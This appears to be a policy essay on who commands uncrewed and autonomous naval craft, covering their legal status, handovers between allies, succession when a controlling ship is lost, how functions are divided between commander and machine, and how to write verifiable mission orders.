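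| Other government ship on non-commercial service | Complete on the high seas | No belligerent rights of its own | Whoever the government appoints |
| Equipment of a parent ship | Derived from the state or the parent ship, and less settled | The parent ship fights, and the craft is its weapon or sensor | The parent ship's captain |

In peacetime the first two statuses give much the same protection, since UNCLOS makes both kinds of ship immune on the high seas from every state except their own. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took an ocean glider that a US survey ship was recovering in the South China Sea. The US government called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", a claim that did not require it to be a warship, and China returned it within days.

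In war, only warship status gives a craft belligerent rights of its own. During work to update the San Remo Manual, an older restatement of the law of naval warfare, there was considerable opposition among experts to counting certain uncrewed systems as warships, according to Lieber Institute's *San Remo and the Newport Manuals on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which notes that the exclusion would bar such craft from conducting attacks. The US handbook, in the copy published by the US Marine Corps, covers unmanned systems under "Other naval craft", beside auxiliary vessels. That heading doesn't determine their legal status, but it gives little support to a claim that every uncrewed craft is a warship.

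The Newport Manual, a newer restatement, gives uncrewed systems their own paragraph. According to the abstract of *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare, Second Edition*, the manual is meant to describe the law as it stands, and it draws on what states do. Letts (2025), in *Updated Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, finds no major doctrinal change between the editions and notes that the manual recognises some variation among states. If practice counts for this much, a navy that wants its craft treated as warships should mark them and name their commanders.

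Treating the craft as equipment avoids the crew problem. *From technology to law* contrasts the warship test with treating a sea drone as a means of warfare, like a torpedo, which puts it under weapons law. A missile launched from a lorry on a beach can lawfully sink a ship even though the lorry is not a warship. This approach suits an explosive boat on a one-way attack better than a craft that patrols for weeks and might stop merchant ships. A Ghost Shark that leaves from a quay also has no parent ship whose equipment it could be.

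*Some current and enduring challenges* explains that in naval warfare the enemy targets the vessel rather than the people in it. A military craft is therefore likely to be a lawful target even if its navy calls it something other than a warship.

The argument over legal status may take decades to settle. Naming a commissioned officer as commander takes little effort, meets one of the conditions for a warship, and is also sensible under the other two statuses.

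### What the commander answers for

Criminal law covers only some of the harm an autonomous craft may cause. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) discusses whether international law can hold anyone liable for what an autonomous weapon does. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a crime normally requires intent and knowledge. If a craft mistakes a fishing boat for a minelayer and sinks it, the commander did not intend a crime and may not have known of any fault.

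Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander may be criminally liable for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. Officers already know the doctrine, which is an advantage, but it concerns crimes by subordinates, and a craft can't commit a crime. A court would have to find a human subordinate guilty of the crime or extend the doctrine to cover machines.

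It is still a good guide to what a commander should do. An officer who reads that a craft misidentified wooden boats at dusk on its last two patrols, then sends it out among wooden boats at dusk, should have known it could misidentify them again. Navies also hold captains to account through inquiries and removal from command when no crime has occurred. They will probably handle most accidents with uncrewed craft that way, and that process has to start with an identified commander.

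### Collisions and people in distress

The 1972 international collision regulations apply to every vessel on the high seas, including warships. Their definition of a vessel includes any watercraft that people use, or could use, for transport on water. A very small ocean glider may fall outside this definition, but a larger surface craft clearly falls within it, whatever its status under Article 29.

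Rule 5 requires a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and every other suitable means, to allow a full appraisal of the risk of collision. It does not explicitly require the person keeping the look-out to be aboard. A watchkeeper ashore using cameras and microphones can therefore meet the rule more easily than software can, provided the link carries enough detail to show a small boat. If it doesn't, software has to keep the look-out. Whether image-classification software can make a "full appraisal" is an open question, and the answer probably depends on whether it detects what a competent sailor would notice.

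Rule 2 adds that obeying the other rules doesn't excuse an owner, master or crew who neglect the ordinary precautions of seamen. It also allows departures from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Such a departure takes judgement, so the orders should state whether the craft may decide on one alone.

Under the regulations, a vessel is "not under command" when exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring as the rules require. At night it shows two red lights. The term is easily misread because it refers to the ability to manoeuvre, not to whether someone is in charge. A craft that steers normally therefore can't claim the status just because nobody is aboard, while a broken rudder can qualify a craft that an officer still commands.

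The regulations matter to an autonomous submarine mainly when it surfaces. UNCLOS requires submarines and other underwater vehicles to travel on the surface and show their flag during innocent passage through another state's territorial sea.

Article 98 of UNCLOS also requires states to make their ships' masters help people in danger at sea. Neves da Luz argues that a remote master must be able to make the ship perform the acts this duty requires, so the master's ability to comply may depend on the craft's design. Hung Cao, the acting US Navy secretary, reported that US forces had used an autonomous vessel, the Corsair II, to rescue two helicopter pilots, according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*. A craft that can't take anyone aboard might still report a position or stay nearby as a marker, but someone has to decide whether it should.

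### What merchant shipping decided in 2026

The IMO's non-mandatory code for autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code, took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships and excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it doesn't apply to the Royal Australian Navy. It is still the most detailed international statement of who is in charge of a ship with nobody aboard.

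Under the code, a human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene when necessary. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be aboard if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. A master taking over should have enough time and information to understand the situation, and should know both the ship and the control centre before accepting responsibility. A navigation system should not use a voyage plan until the master has approved it.

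A navy could adopt most of this now. The rule of one master at a time is the most useful part because it prevents both gaps and overlaps in command. Neves da Luz warns that appointing a master achieves little if that person lacks the information, time, authority or means to act. He calls this a "capability gap", and it makes Elish's moral crumple zone likely.

Other parts of the code transfer poorly. A commander can't intervene in a submerged craft that is out of contact, so applying the rule strictly would keep such craft in port or on the surface. The code's 30-day minimum for keeping records is also too short for craft that may stay at sea for months, because an investigator would want records from the whole voyage.

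There is little practical experience with the code so far. According to Neves da Luz, the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, after a period of gathering experience. He wants that period used to test changes of command between control centres and failed attempts to intervene.

### When an ally takes control

Suppose an Australian Bluebottle is watching a strait, and a nearby American destroyer has a better link to it than the control centre in Australia does. The Royal Australian Navy wants a common control environment partly so that allies can share craft in situations like this, but it also wants the craft to be under Australian command.

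The two aims are compatible if Australia lends control and keeps command. Allied governments already do something similar with crewed ships when they place a frigate under a foreign admiral's operational control for a particular task while their own officers keep full command. Article 29 also allows for this. The commander's commission must come from the state that owns the ship, but the crew need only be under regular armed forces discipline, and the text doesn't specify whose. An American sailor could therefore arguably count as crew of the Bluebottle, but its commander would need an Australian commission.

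One argument against this reading comes from the 1907 Hague Convention on converting merchant ships into warships, a precursor of the modern definition. It required the ship to be under the "immediate control" of its flag state, which would be hard to reconcile with control by a foreign destroyer. UNCLOS left those words out of its definition, so the arrangement is probably sound, but Australia would be in a stronger position if it could take back control of the craft at any time.

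The Australian officer should decide in advance what the destroyer may do. It might be allowed to steer the Bluebottle within the patrol area and point its cameras, but not to assign it another task, take it out of the area or pass control to a third navy. The countries' legal duties also differ. Letts notes that only some states are bound by Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Australia is a party and the United States isn't, so the destroyer's captain could lawfully give an order that an Australian officer could not. The Australian officer therefore needs a way to refuse such an order. If no link allows that, the craft itself has to reject commands that exceed the control Australia lent.

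The handover can also leave the craft under nobody's control if the Australian operator releases it before the destroyer takes over. The safest rule is that the current operator keeps control until the receiving ship has accepted it and the craft has confirmed the change, with both ends recording the time. To transfer command as well, Australia would have to give the craft to the other navy, which would make it another state's ship.

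### When the controlling ship sinks

On 14 October 2026 Cao announced that the strike group of the US aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* had deployed with a large uncrewed surface vessel, the first carrier group to do so. Press reports identify the vessel as *Seahawk*, a trimaran about 42 metres long. The group left San Diego on 8 October according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, or in late September according to The Straits Times. *Seahawk*'s maker, Leidos, says the carrier's personnel had already operated the vessel in an exercise near Hawaii.

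*Seahawk* carried no weapons when the US Navy received it in 2021. Cao spoke of "having more guns out there", but Berliner Zeitung's *US-Marine setzt erstmals Drohnenschiff mit Flugzeugträger ein* found no confirmation that the ship is now armed. People can still supervise it and intervene from a distance.

Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, published after the announcement, quotes Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US chief of naval operations, on the difficulty of repeating Ukraine's success with uncrewed systems across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific. The title's question is hard to answer at that range because there may be no friendly control station nearby to take over if the mothership is lost.

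Suppose a destroyer controls an uncrewed craft and the destroyer's captain commands it. If a missile sinks the destroyer, the craft loses both its commander and its control station, though it may have three weeks of fuel left. A crewed escort would carry on under its own captain.

If the destroyer controlling a craft is lost, the craft's legal status affects what happens next. If the craft was the destroyer's equipment, another captain would have to take it over. That matters a good deal for a patrol craft, though little for a torpedo. If the craft had its own commander on another ship or ashore, that person is still in command, and the navy only has to restore control. This is a good reason not to make the captain of the controlling ship the craft's commander by default.

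Where the captain does command the craft, the orders should name a successor. Command can pass immediately because it is an authority and doesn't depend on a radio link. Control may take hours or days to recover, and the craft's lost-link behaviour determines what it does until then. Under the test Liivoja and colleagues propose, a craft that follows a dead captain's intent might still count as under command. But a dead captain can't be held accountable, so a living person has to hold the authority.

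The successor should be ashore or on a different ship from the commander, so that one missile can't hit both. He or she needs the craft's codes and a recent position for it. The MASS Code requires time for familiarization, and there won't be any after the commander's ship sinks, so the successor has to read and accept the orders before the craft sails.

It may not be clear at first that the destroyer has sunk, because a damaged radio produces the same silence. If only the radio has failed, two officers could each believe that they command the craft. To deal with this, the orders can set a period of silence after which command passes, and state that the first captain gets it back only when the successor returns it.

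An enemy might also capture a control station intact. For merchant ships, the MASS Code calls for a separate means of cutting off a compromised control centre, after which the ship waits in a safe state or is controlled from another location. A naval craft likewise needs to be able to reject commands from a captured station.

If the destroyer was American and the craft was a borrowed Bluebottle, the Australian officer was in command throughout and still is.

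### Questions for a reviewer

Someone reviewing the mission beforehand, with only the orders to go by, should be able to answer these questions:

1. Who commands the craft at three in the morning on the ninth day? The answer should be one name.
2. Does that officer hold a commission from the state that owns the craft, and has he or she accepted the orders?
3. What legal status does the state claim for the craft, and does any task go beyond what that status allows?
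4. Are all the operators under military discipline? If not, what may the others do?
5. Who or what keeps the look-out, and who hears about a risk of collision?
6. Who decides whether the craft should help people in distress?
7. Which functions may an ally control, and how does the commander take them back?
8. What completes a handover, and who has the craft if the link fails halfway through?
9. Who takes command if the controlling ship sinks, after how long a silence, and from where?
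10. Will the record of orders, handovers and interventions survive until somebody can read it?

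## Dividing the work between commander and machine

Naming a commander establishes who is responsible for a mission, but not which parts of the work that officer should do. A commander cannot approve every rudder movement on a month-long patrol, but the software's ability to steer well does not justify letting it run the rest of the patrol.

A level of autonomy, like a type of control, fits a single function better than a whole craft. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) reaches this conclusion about highly autonomous warships. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes that a definition of an autonomous weapon should state which functions are autonomous and to what level.

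Even a single function can be divided between a person and software. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that separates a function into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For instance, software might find and sort every sonar contact, a person might pick the one to approach, and the software might then steer there.

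The division of work also depends on the mission. A month after a US Navy Corsair helped rescue a helicopter crew in June 2026, three Corsairs struck a naval maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran, according to Army Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026). How much a commander can leave to a Corsair during a search does not reliably indicate how much he can leave to it during an attack.

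The US Navy plans to use "Delegated Autonomy Levels" to define what a unit, crewed or not, may do independently. Admiral Caudle said these will depend partly on how well the unit can sense the battlespace, work out what matters and deliver effects without waiting for headquarters. A craft may be good at sensing but bad at working out what matters, so a single level per unit would hide a difference the commander needs to know about.

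### The maturity model

The Royal Australian Navy does separate the functions in the autonomy maturity model in its Campaign Plan. The model has six groups, known together as SCMILE:

- **Sensing:** observing the surroundings.
- **Command and control:** planning and conducting the mission, coordinating with other craft, and the interface with people.
- **Mobility:** navigating and avoiding obstacles.
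- **Information:** communications, links to other command systems, use of data, and cyber defence.
- **Logistics:** replenishment.
- **Effects:** delivering the result the mission exists for, which may or may not involve a weapon.

Each function has a scale from 0 to 5. The navy marks each level as available, developing or future, and sets goals for twelve months and five years ahead. It labels the published chart as illustrative and keeps the detailed metrics classified, so an outsider can't tell what level 3 for navigation requires.

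Frizell and Weir's public scale, adapted from the car industry, gives some idea of what such levels can mean. At levels 0 to 2 the operator is in control, with increasing help from the automation. At level 3 the automation is in control and a person monitors it. At level 4 the automation can run alone in selected environments, and at level 5 it can run alone in any environment.

The model is mainly useful for showing which function limits a craft. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that in 2026 a T38 Devil Ray, an uncrewed US Navy surface craft, ran for 192 hours without an escort, going about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific and returning by itself. The voyage is good evidence about the craft's mobility off California, but little evidence about whether it could tell a fishing boat from a minelayer.

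The Australian chart confusingly rates "maturity / autonomy" on a single scale, though a remote-control link can be fully mature and involve no autonomy. A high rating shows only that a machine could take over a function, and the commander still has to decide whether it should.

### Five ways to share a decision

The Campaign Plan also describes five modes of human-machine interaction, which the navy credits to MIT. The examples here are illustrations.

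| Mode | How person and machine share the decision | Naval example |
|---|---|---|
| Automator | The machine has nearly all the context and acts quickly, and a person would only slow it down | Software corrects the rudder as the tide pushes a craft off its survey line |
| Decider | The machine finds a solution, which a person may need to check for context it lacks | Software plots a route through an anchorage, and an officer who knows that a tanker is about to leave checks it |
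| Recommender | The machine gives advice from historical data, and a person accepts or rejects it and gives feedback | Software suggests replacing a Bluebottle's rudder bearing, and an engineer inspects it first |
| Illuminator | The machine finds patterns in people's behaviour or decisions | Software shows that a trawler's transponder goes off whenever it nears a seabed cable |
| Evaluator | A person devises the plan, and the machine tests its consequences | A commander wants to move three craft to a strait, and a simulation shows the harbour entrance unwatched for six hours |

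"Decider" is a misleading name, since a person may still make the final decision. The navy recommends the evaluator mode for complex, fast-moving situations where mistakes would be serious, although speed is usually a reason to rely on the machine. It reasons that people are better placed to come up with ideas in such situations, but that only helps if they have enough time to do so.

Most of the modes also assume that a person is in contact with the machine. When a submerged craft has to act, it works as an automator by default, even if it has very little of the context that mode is supposed to require. The modes therefore describe ways of sharing a decision, but a planner needs some other basis for choosing between them.

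### Four questions for each function

For every function on a mission, the planner can ask:

1. How long is there to decide?
2. Does the person know something the machine does not?
3. Can anyone undo the action?
4. How bad is an error?

People ashore often have extra information, such as that a ferry is running late or that a suspicious shape on the seabed is an old mooring. But they can also know less, because remote operators lack the physical cues they would have aboard and depend more on the technology, as Lynch (2025) notes in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*. An operator who sees only the software's picture can still help identify unusual objects, which Frizell and Weir think people recognise much better than current systems do.

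What a person knows also depends on where they are. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) imagines two F-35 pilots who lose contact with headquarters on the way to a target. They check their fuel, the threat and the risk to others, adjust their approach and release missiles that then refine their own routes. Visser uses the case to argue for keeping a human in charge of the decision to proceed or abort. The argument works because the pilots are in the cockpit, whereas an uncrewed craft that lost contact would have no one aboard to make those checks.

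A less dramatic action isn't always easier to undo. An operator can reverse a turn within a minute, but can't take back a short radio message that has given away a submarine's position.

If there is time and the commander knows something useful, the craft should wait for a decision whenever a mistake would be serious or permanent. If the commander has nothing to add, waiting wastes time, so the craft should act and report. If there is no time but the commander's knowledge matters, the commander has to put that knowledge into the orders beforehand, or the craft should do something reversible, such as stopping.

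Sometimes none of these will do, because the action cannot be undone, an error would be grave, and nobody can specify in advance what would make the action right. In that case, the craft should not have that function on that mission. This option is easy to overlook if the form offers only "person or machine".

These rules roughly match a view in RINA's *Autonomy as a capability multiplier* that navigation and collision avoidance are bounded enough for some autonomous action, while mission management needs closer human supervision. But a commander can't supervise a submerged craft more closely, and can only narrow the mission so that less of it needs managing.

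The division of work should also separate estimating a risk from accepting it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) consider which principles of mission command could apply to machines. They doubt that mutual trust could, since a machine can't return it, but think risk acceptance suits machines well, because a machine can quantify a risk and determine a course of action. Software may well estimate the chance of losing a craft better than an officer would. But the commander should decide whether a survey is worth a 2% chance of loss, because that depends on what the survey is for.

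### How much time a person has

The time before a collision is the distance divided by the closing speed. A person has only part of that time to decide, because detecting the hazard, sending messages and carrying out the decision also take time.

Two vessels 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots will meet in 4/30 of an hour, or 8 minutes. Suppose the steps take this long:

| Step | Time |
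|---|---|
| Software detects the other vessel and raises an alarm | 30 seconds |
| The link carries the picture ashore and the order back | 10 seconds |
| The operator works out what is happening | 2 minutes |
| The operator decides | 1 minute |
| The craft turns far enough to pass safely | 2 minutes |
| **Total** | **5 minutes 40 seconds** |

That leaves 2 minutes 20 seconds to spare, so a remote operator with a working link can make this decision. But an operator who spent three minutes on another craft would use up that margin.

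The result also depends heavily on how far away the craft's sensors can detect another vessel. The distance between the vessels shrinks by about 2.8 miles during those steps. If the sensors detect a low wooden boat at only 1 mile, 2 minutes remain, and the turn takes all of that time, so the software must start the turn itself. With a better sensor, a person could again make the decision without any change to the software.

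A missile detected at 15 kilometres and flying at 300 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds. If detection and the defensive response take 10 seconds each, a person has 30 seconds to intervene. A warfare officer who has rehearsed the situation might stop a mistaken response in that time, but an operator ashore who was looking at something else would barely have time to start understanding it. As with Aegis, the commander makes the main decision earlier, when choosing whether to switch on an automatic defence.

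An underwater vehicle that reports every 12 hours cannot practically consult anyone about a sudden hazard. With ten minutes' warning, the chance that a scheduled report falls within that time is about 1 in 72, and the average wait for the next report is six hours. Surfacing early takes time and may reveal the vehicle. But a person can keep the many decisions that can wait for the next report, such as whether to go back over a blurred patch of seabed.

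Navies should measure how long their own operators take, because the figures in the table above are only illustrations and a planner could easily assume two minutes for a job that takes five.

### A harbour survey

Suppose a cyclone has closed a small port to large ships, and a relief ship is due in two days. The commander has two surface craft with sonar, three small underwater vehicles to search around the wharves, and a control station on the pier. Ferries are still running. (The example is hypothetical. The navy has cancelled SEA 1905, the programme that was meant to supply autonomous craft for this kind of work.)

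Distances in a harbour are short, so there is much less time to avoid a collision than the 8 minutes available in the open sea. A ferry at 20 knots, half a mile from a craft heading towards it at 5 knots, would hit it in 72 seconds.

| Function | Time to decide | What a person adds | Can anyone undo it? | Cost of an error | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which berths to survey first | Hours | Knows which ship is coming and what it carries | Yes, but hours are lost | Relief arrives late | Commander decides, software tests the plan |
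| Keeping to the survey line | Seconds | Nothing | Yes | A gap to cover again | Machine |
| Surface craft avoiding traffic | About a minute, sometimes less | Knows the timetable and can radio the ferry | A turn, yes; a collision, no | Deaths | Machine slows or turns at once; operator keeps craft out of the ferry lane at crossing times |
| Underwater vehicle avoiding obstacles | Seconds | Nothing at that moment | Usually | A lost vehicle | Machine, within limits of depth and area |
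| Classifying sonar contacts | Hours | Knows the harbour's old moorings and junk | Yes, until the port opens | A ship hits a wreck | Machine sorts, person judges |
| Reassigning work when a craft fails | Minutes | Knows which berths matter most | Yes | Delay | Machine reassigns and reports, but may not drop a priority berth |
| Moving an object on the seabed | Hours | Can find out whether it might explode | No | Deaths | No craft has this function; commander calls in specialists |
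| Declaring the channel safe | Hours | Can weigh the risk to the ship against the need for relief | Only until a ship enters | A lost ship | Commander |

Planners can remove most of the urgent encounters by keeping craft out of the ferry lane at crossing times. This does more for safety than a better way of dividing those encounters between commander and machine.

"Operator" in the table may also mean several people in different places. *Crewed–Uncrewed Teaming* (van den Oever and Heeman, 2026) describes a 2026 test by the Royal Netherlands Navy of two ways to arrange them. Twelve naval professionals took a simulated frigate across the Mediterranean with four autonomous surface vessels, and had to deal with a suspicious contact and a propulsion fault. In one arrangement, six people, including an analyst ashore who gave technical support, worked from four places. In the other, four people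 worked from two places. The larger team had a lower workload and performed better, according to preliminary results from the Dutch research institute MARIN (2026).

It also had two more people and specialised workstations, so the test can't show whether spreading people out was what helped. The test didn't vary how much the machines did, either. *Method for Designing Operational Management Concepts for Low-Crewed Surface Vessels* (2025) describes the Dutch navy's broader method for designing such arrangements on ships with small crews. Visser's three missions divide machine functions from human judgement, but they are thought experiments. There is therefore still little direct evidence that one division of functions works better than another at sea.

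### How a division goes wrong

Functions can move to the machine without anyone deciding that they should. On the first morning of a survey, an operator examines every sonar contact and agrees with the software 200 times in a row. By the next afternoon she is approving a screenful at a time, and the software is now classifying the contacts, although under the orders that is still a person's job.

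Agreeing with the software on 200 easy cases gives an operator little evidence of how it will handle the odd object that a person is there to catch, and the operator will be out of practice when one appears. Relying on the software without checking closely may still be justified if it is good enough. The Royal Australian Navy wants its people to "trust but verify", with trust in proportion to risk. If the evidence supports giving the software more of the work, the commander should change the division openly.

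A division of work can also be impossible from the start. If the craft produce 1,200 contacts and one operator has a four-hour shift to approve them, she has 12 seconds for each. If judging a contact properly takes a minute, she can get through only 240. The commander could add four reviewers, allow more time, or let the software discard the 960 least worrying contacts while the operator checks a sample of them. Discarding a contact is a decision, and the commander should know that the software is making it.

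Frizell and Weir are particularly wary of relying on a person to take over when automation fails. Failures tend to come quickly and in difficult conditions, and the operator must then step in without having followed events. An automatic recovery system can make this worse, because if it fails too, the person takes over later, when there is more damage. For warships, they would avoid levels 3 and 4 where possible. Either the operator should stay in control with some help, or the machine should do a complete task without relying on a person to step in.

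That advice seems right for a ship under attack but too strict for the harbour, where a slow survey craft can usually stop and wait while the operator takes ten minutes to understand the problem. Their warning about where a task begins and ends applies everywhere, however. A manufacturer may call a craft's surveying fully autonomous even though somebody has to free its propeller from ropes and check the data before the craft leaves the area. A navy that accepted this description would wrongly plan for no operator.

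Finally, two functions that are normally safe separately, such as towing a boat and accelerating it under its own power, can be dangerous together. Some weeks before July 2025, a support boat was towing an autonomous boat in a US Navy test when the autonomous boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

In a separate test off California that July, one autonomous boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software fault (The Japan Times, 2025). An anonymous source told Reuters that both incidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The navy and the companies declined to comment, so this explanation comes from a single source.

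The same kind of boundary exists wherever different firms supply different functions. In a 2026 demonstration for the US Navy near Long Beach, a 368-ton vessel combined HD Hyundai's navigation software with Anduril's mission software. According to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*, the companies reported mission changes, coordination between vessels and responses to system failures. The trial lasted about three and a half hours, too short to reveal much about rare interactions.

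In the harbour, collision avoidance might turn one craft away from a ferry. The software that shares out the work would then detect a gap in the survey and send the second craft to fill it, into the ferry's path. The eight functions in the table make 28 pairs, few enough to check by hand for such conflicts. The planner can concentrate on pairs that share something, such as a stretch of water, a rudder, a battery or a radio channel. In the harbour, it would be enough to bar any craft from filling a gap while another is avoiding traffic there.

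### Changing the division during a mission

A fixed division also has drawbacks. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) warns that rigid roles may make a system less flexible, and that traditional methods of allocating functions work poorly for highly autonomous systems. The alternative is to let the division change during the mission. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) notes that if the system changes its own level of automation, people may accept it less readily and may not know enough about the situation to do their part. It also notes that people have more work if they must make the changes themselves.

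A reasonable compromise is to let the operator take back a function at any time, but let only the commander give the machine more control than the orders allow. The machine could still move to a safer state by itself, for example by stopping, as long as it alerted the operator.

When the link breaks, every function that a person held passes to the machine or stops, without anyone choosing it. The planner should therefore fill in the last column of the table twice, once for when the link works and once for when it doesn't. The second entry is easy for sonar contacts, since the craft can store them until somebody can look at them. It is harder for the ferry lane, because the operator can no longer warn the ferry or pass on a change to the timetable. The safest entry there is probably for the craft to leave the lane and stay out.

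## Writing orders for a craft that may lose contact

Once the link breaks, a craft can act only on instructions written before it left. An officer sent to survey a channel would know to stay out of another country's waters and report a mine at once without being told, but software has to be given both rules explicitly. The commander's intent therefore has to be written as instructions covering the goal, the area, the time limits, what the craft may and may not do, when it must stop, and how it should behave if it loses contact.

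Each instruction also needs a test that the craft can run using its own sensors and clock. "Keep well clear of fishing boats" is a good order for a sailor, but a craft also needs a distance and a way to measure it. Other parts of the intent have no test, so the planner has to build them into the plan. If half a map on time is worth more than a whole map two days late, the planner puts the more useful half first and sets a time for the craft to leave, whether or not the map is finished.

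Devitt's advance control directive is mainly meant to ensure that the commander understands the order. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in Monterey, have worked on writing the order in a form that a computer can check before launch, and a navy could use both approaches.

### Devitt's advance control directive

Devitt models her directives on medical ones, which date from the 1970s, and borrows the conditions that make them valid. Ticking yes or no isn't enough, and a medical directive has more legal weight if the patient understood the treatments and discussed them repeatedly with a medical team than if it follows a single conversation. A commander would likewise have to work with the system in trials and simulation before authorising anything.

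The simulation runs at a speed a person can follow. It speeds up slow missions, so ten days of surveying might take an hour and the commander is still alert for each decision. It slows down fast missions, so a twenty-second exchange might take twenty minutes and the commander can work through each step and its probabilities. (These figures are illustrative.) For a swarm, analysts run many tests at high speed and show the commander how much the results vary.

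Speeding up a simulated mission means choosing which hours to skip, and some of those hours may be important. The people who built the simulation probably shouldn't make that choice alone. A rehearsal for lost contact also needs to include bad information. Devitt describes a wargaming tool that delays messages and corrupts sensor readings, which can lead simulated subordinates to carry out orders their commander did not intend. The tool still needed development when she wrote about it.

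Devitt would have the commander prepare the directive with legal advisers, simulation experts, decision scientists, engineers and people with operational experience. She divides the work using eight functions of command from the military historian Martin van Creveld:

| Function of command | Before launch | While the craft is out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information on own forces, the enemy, weather and terrain | Staff assemble past data and forecasts | The craft senses conditions and notes any difference from those data |
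| Store, sort and display it | Engineers build a digital model of the area | The craft processes data on board |
| Assess the situation | The team works through scenarios at several speeds | The craft compares what it senses with the scenarios |
| Analyse objectives and find alternative means | The team tests the alternatives in simulation | The craft uses approved means, according to their chance of success |
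| Decide | The team sets the options and what triggers each | The craft decides within them, for example after an unexpected loss of fuel |
| Plan | The team sets the sequence of actions | The craft follows the sequence |
| Write and send orders, and check that the recipient understands them | The team checks that the system interprets them properly | The craft executes them |
| Monitor the result and start again | Results from simulation adjust the limits | The craft keeps a record and hands it over when contact resumes |

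The last row shows that a commander who issues a directive gives up the ability to correct an order that is going badly, which he can do by monitoring a crewed ship in contact. He can still learn from simulation before launch and from the record afterwards, but the record can only improve the next directive.

The document would describe the craft, the conditions it is suited to, the missions the commander authorises and the legal obligations that apply. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. It would also cover safety, the recovery of a damaged craft and the records the craft must keep. Devitt's list has no separate entry for what the craft should do when two instructions conflict, though the commander's attitude to risk could cover this.

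Devitt presents all this as a proposal and reports no trial. Writing the first directive for a new craft would be laborious, but she expects armed forces to build a library of directives they can reuse.

### Orders that a computer can check

The stated aim of the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* is for commanders to be confident that a craft will do what they order and won't do what they forbid. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) describe the method in full in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*. The weapons manufacturer Raytheon funded their project.

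Planners write a mission as a sequence of goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or exception, and the planners specify what the craft does next in each case. An exception means the craft has broken a constraint, is about to break one, or has met a problem that fits neither of the other outcomes. Planners choose the goals from a vocabulary of twelve, including search, patrol, rendezvous and attack, and write them in a structured text file that both people and programs can read.

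Brutzman (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, gives a short example, without exceptions:

| Goal | Next if it succeeds | Next if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take samples in area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Make a rendezvous in area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery point | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

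There are 18 paths through this mission, and there would be 35 if an exception at any goal ended it. A computer can try every path and confirm that the craft always reaches an end. It would find nothing wrong here, but an officer might. If the first search fails, the craft goes on to area B, but if the sampling fails, it goes straight to the recovery point without searching area B. The planner may have wanted that, but only somebody who knows the mission's purpose can tell.

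The researchers chose such simple logic after trying something more ambitious. Their first vehicle, Phoenix, went to sea in the mid-1990s with software designed to reason like a submarine commander. It worked, but they realised that they could not, in general, prove a mission correct with such software. For its successor, Aries, they limited each mission to a fixed number of states and proved it correct by checking every possible outcome.

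A correctly formatted file can still contain a senseless order. In *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues therefore add a check on the order's meaning. They use an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations allowed between them. One rule is that a mission must start with exactly one goal. Software can use these rules to search the order for contradictions and missing prerequisites. Planners then run the mission in simulation.

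According to Brutzman, the logic cannot express two further rules: that the craft can recognise every constraint in its mission, and that it can accomplish every goal. A commander would probably care about these two most. An order to keep 500 metres from whales can pass every logical check even if the craft receiving it can't detect whales.

Searches and patrols repeat the same steps, so orders for them need stopping conditions. Otherwise a craft told to search until it finds something may never return. Brutzman and colleagues list a maximum number of passes, a deadline, diminishing returns, low power, damage, danger to friendly forces and a human order. In 2020 they had not yet expressed all of these conditions precisely in their mission language.

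They would also compress, digitally sign and encrypt each order, so that the craft can reject orders from anyone else. A shared record of messages would reveal any that were missed, which matters if a craft receives a commander's permission but not the message withdrawing it.

### What the researchers demonstrated

Phoenix worked at sea and Aries completed its planned missions, but neither had ethical constraints in its software. Missions with such constraints are at a much earlier stage. By 2020 the researchers had run one, the recovery of a sailor who has fallen overboard, in a simulation with a human participant. They had designed three more, in which craft track a lifeboat beyond the horizon, deter pirates, and respond to a false signal planted on a hospital ship. They had diagrammed the decisions for each of these three and laid out the missions in a simulator, but acknowledged that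 they still needed to demonstrate the full method on all the missions.

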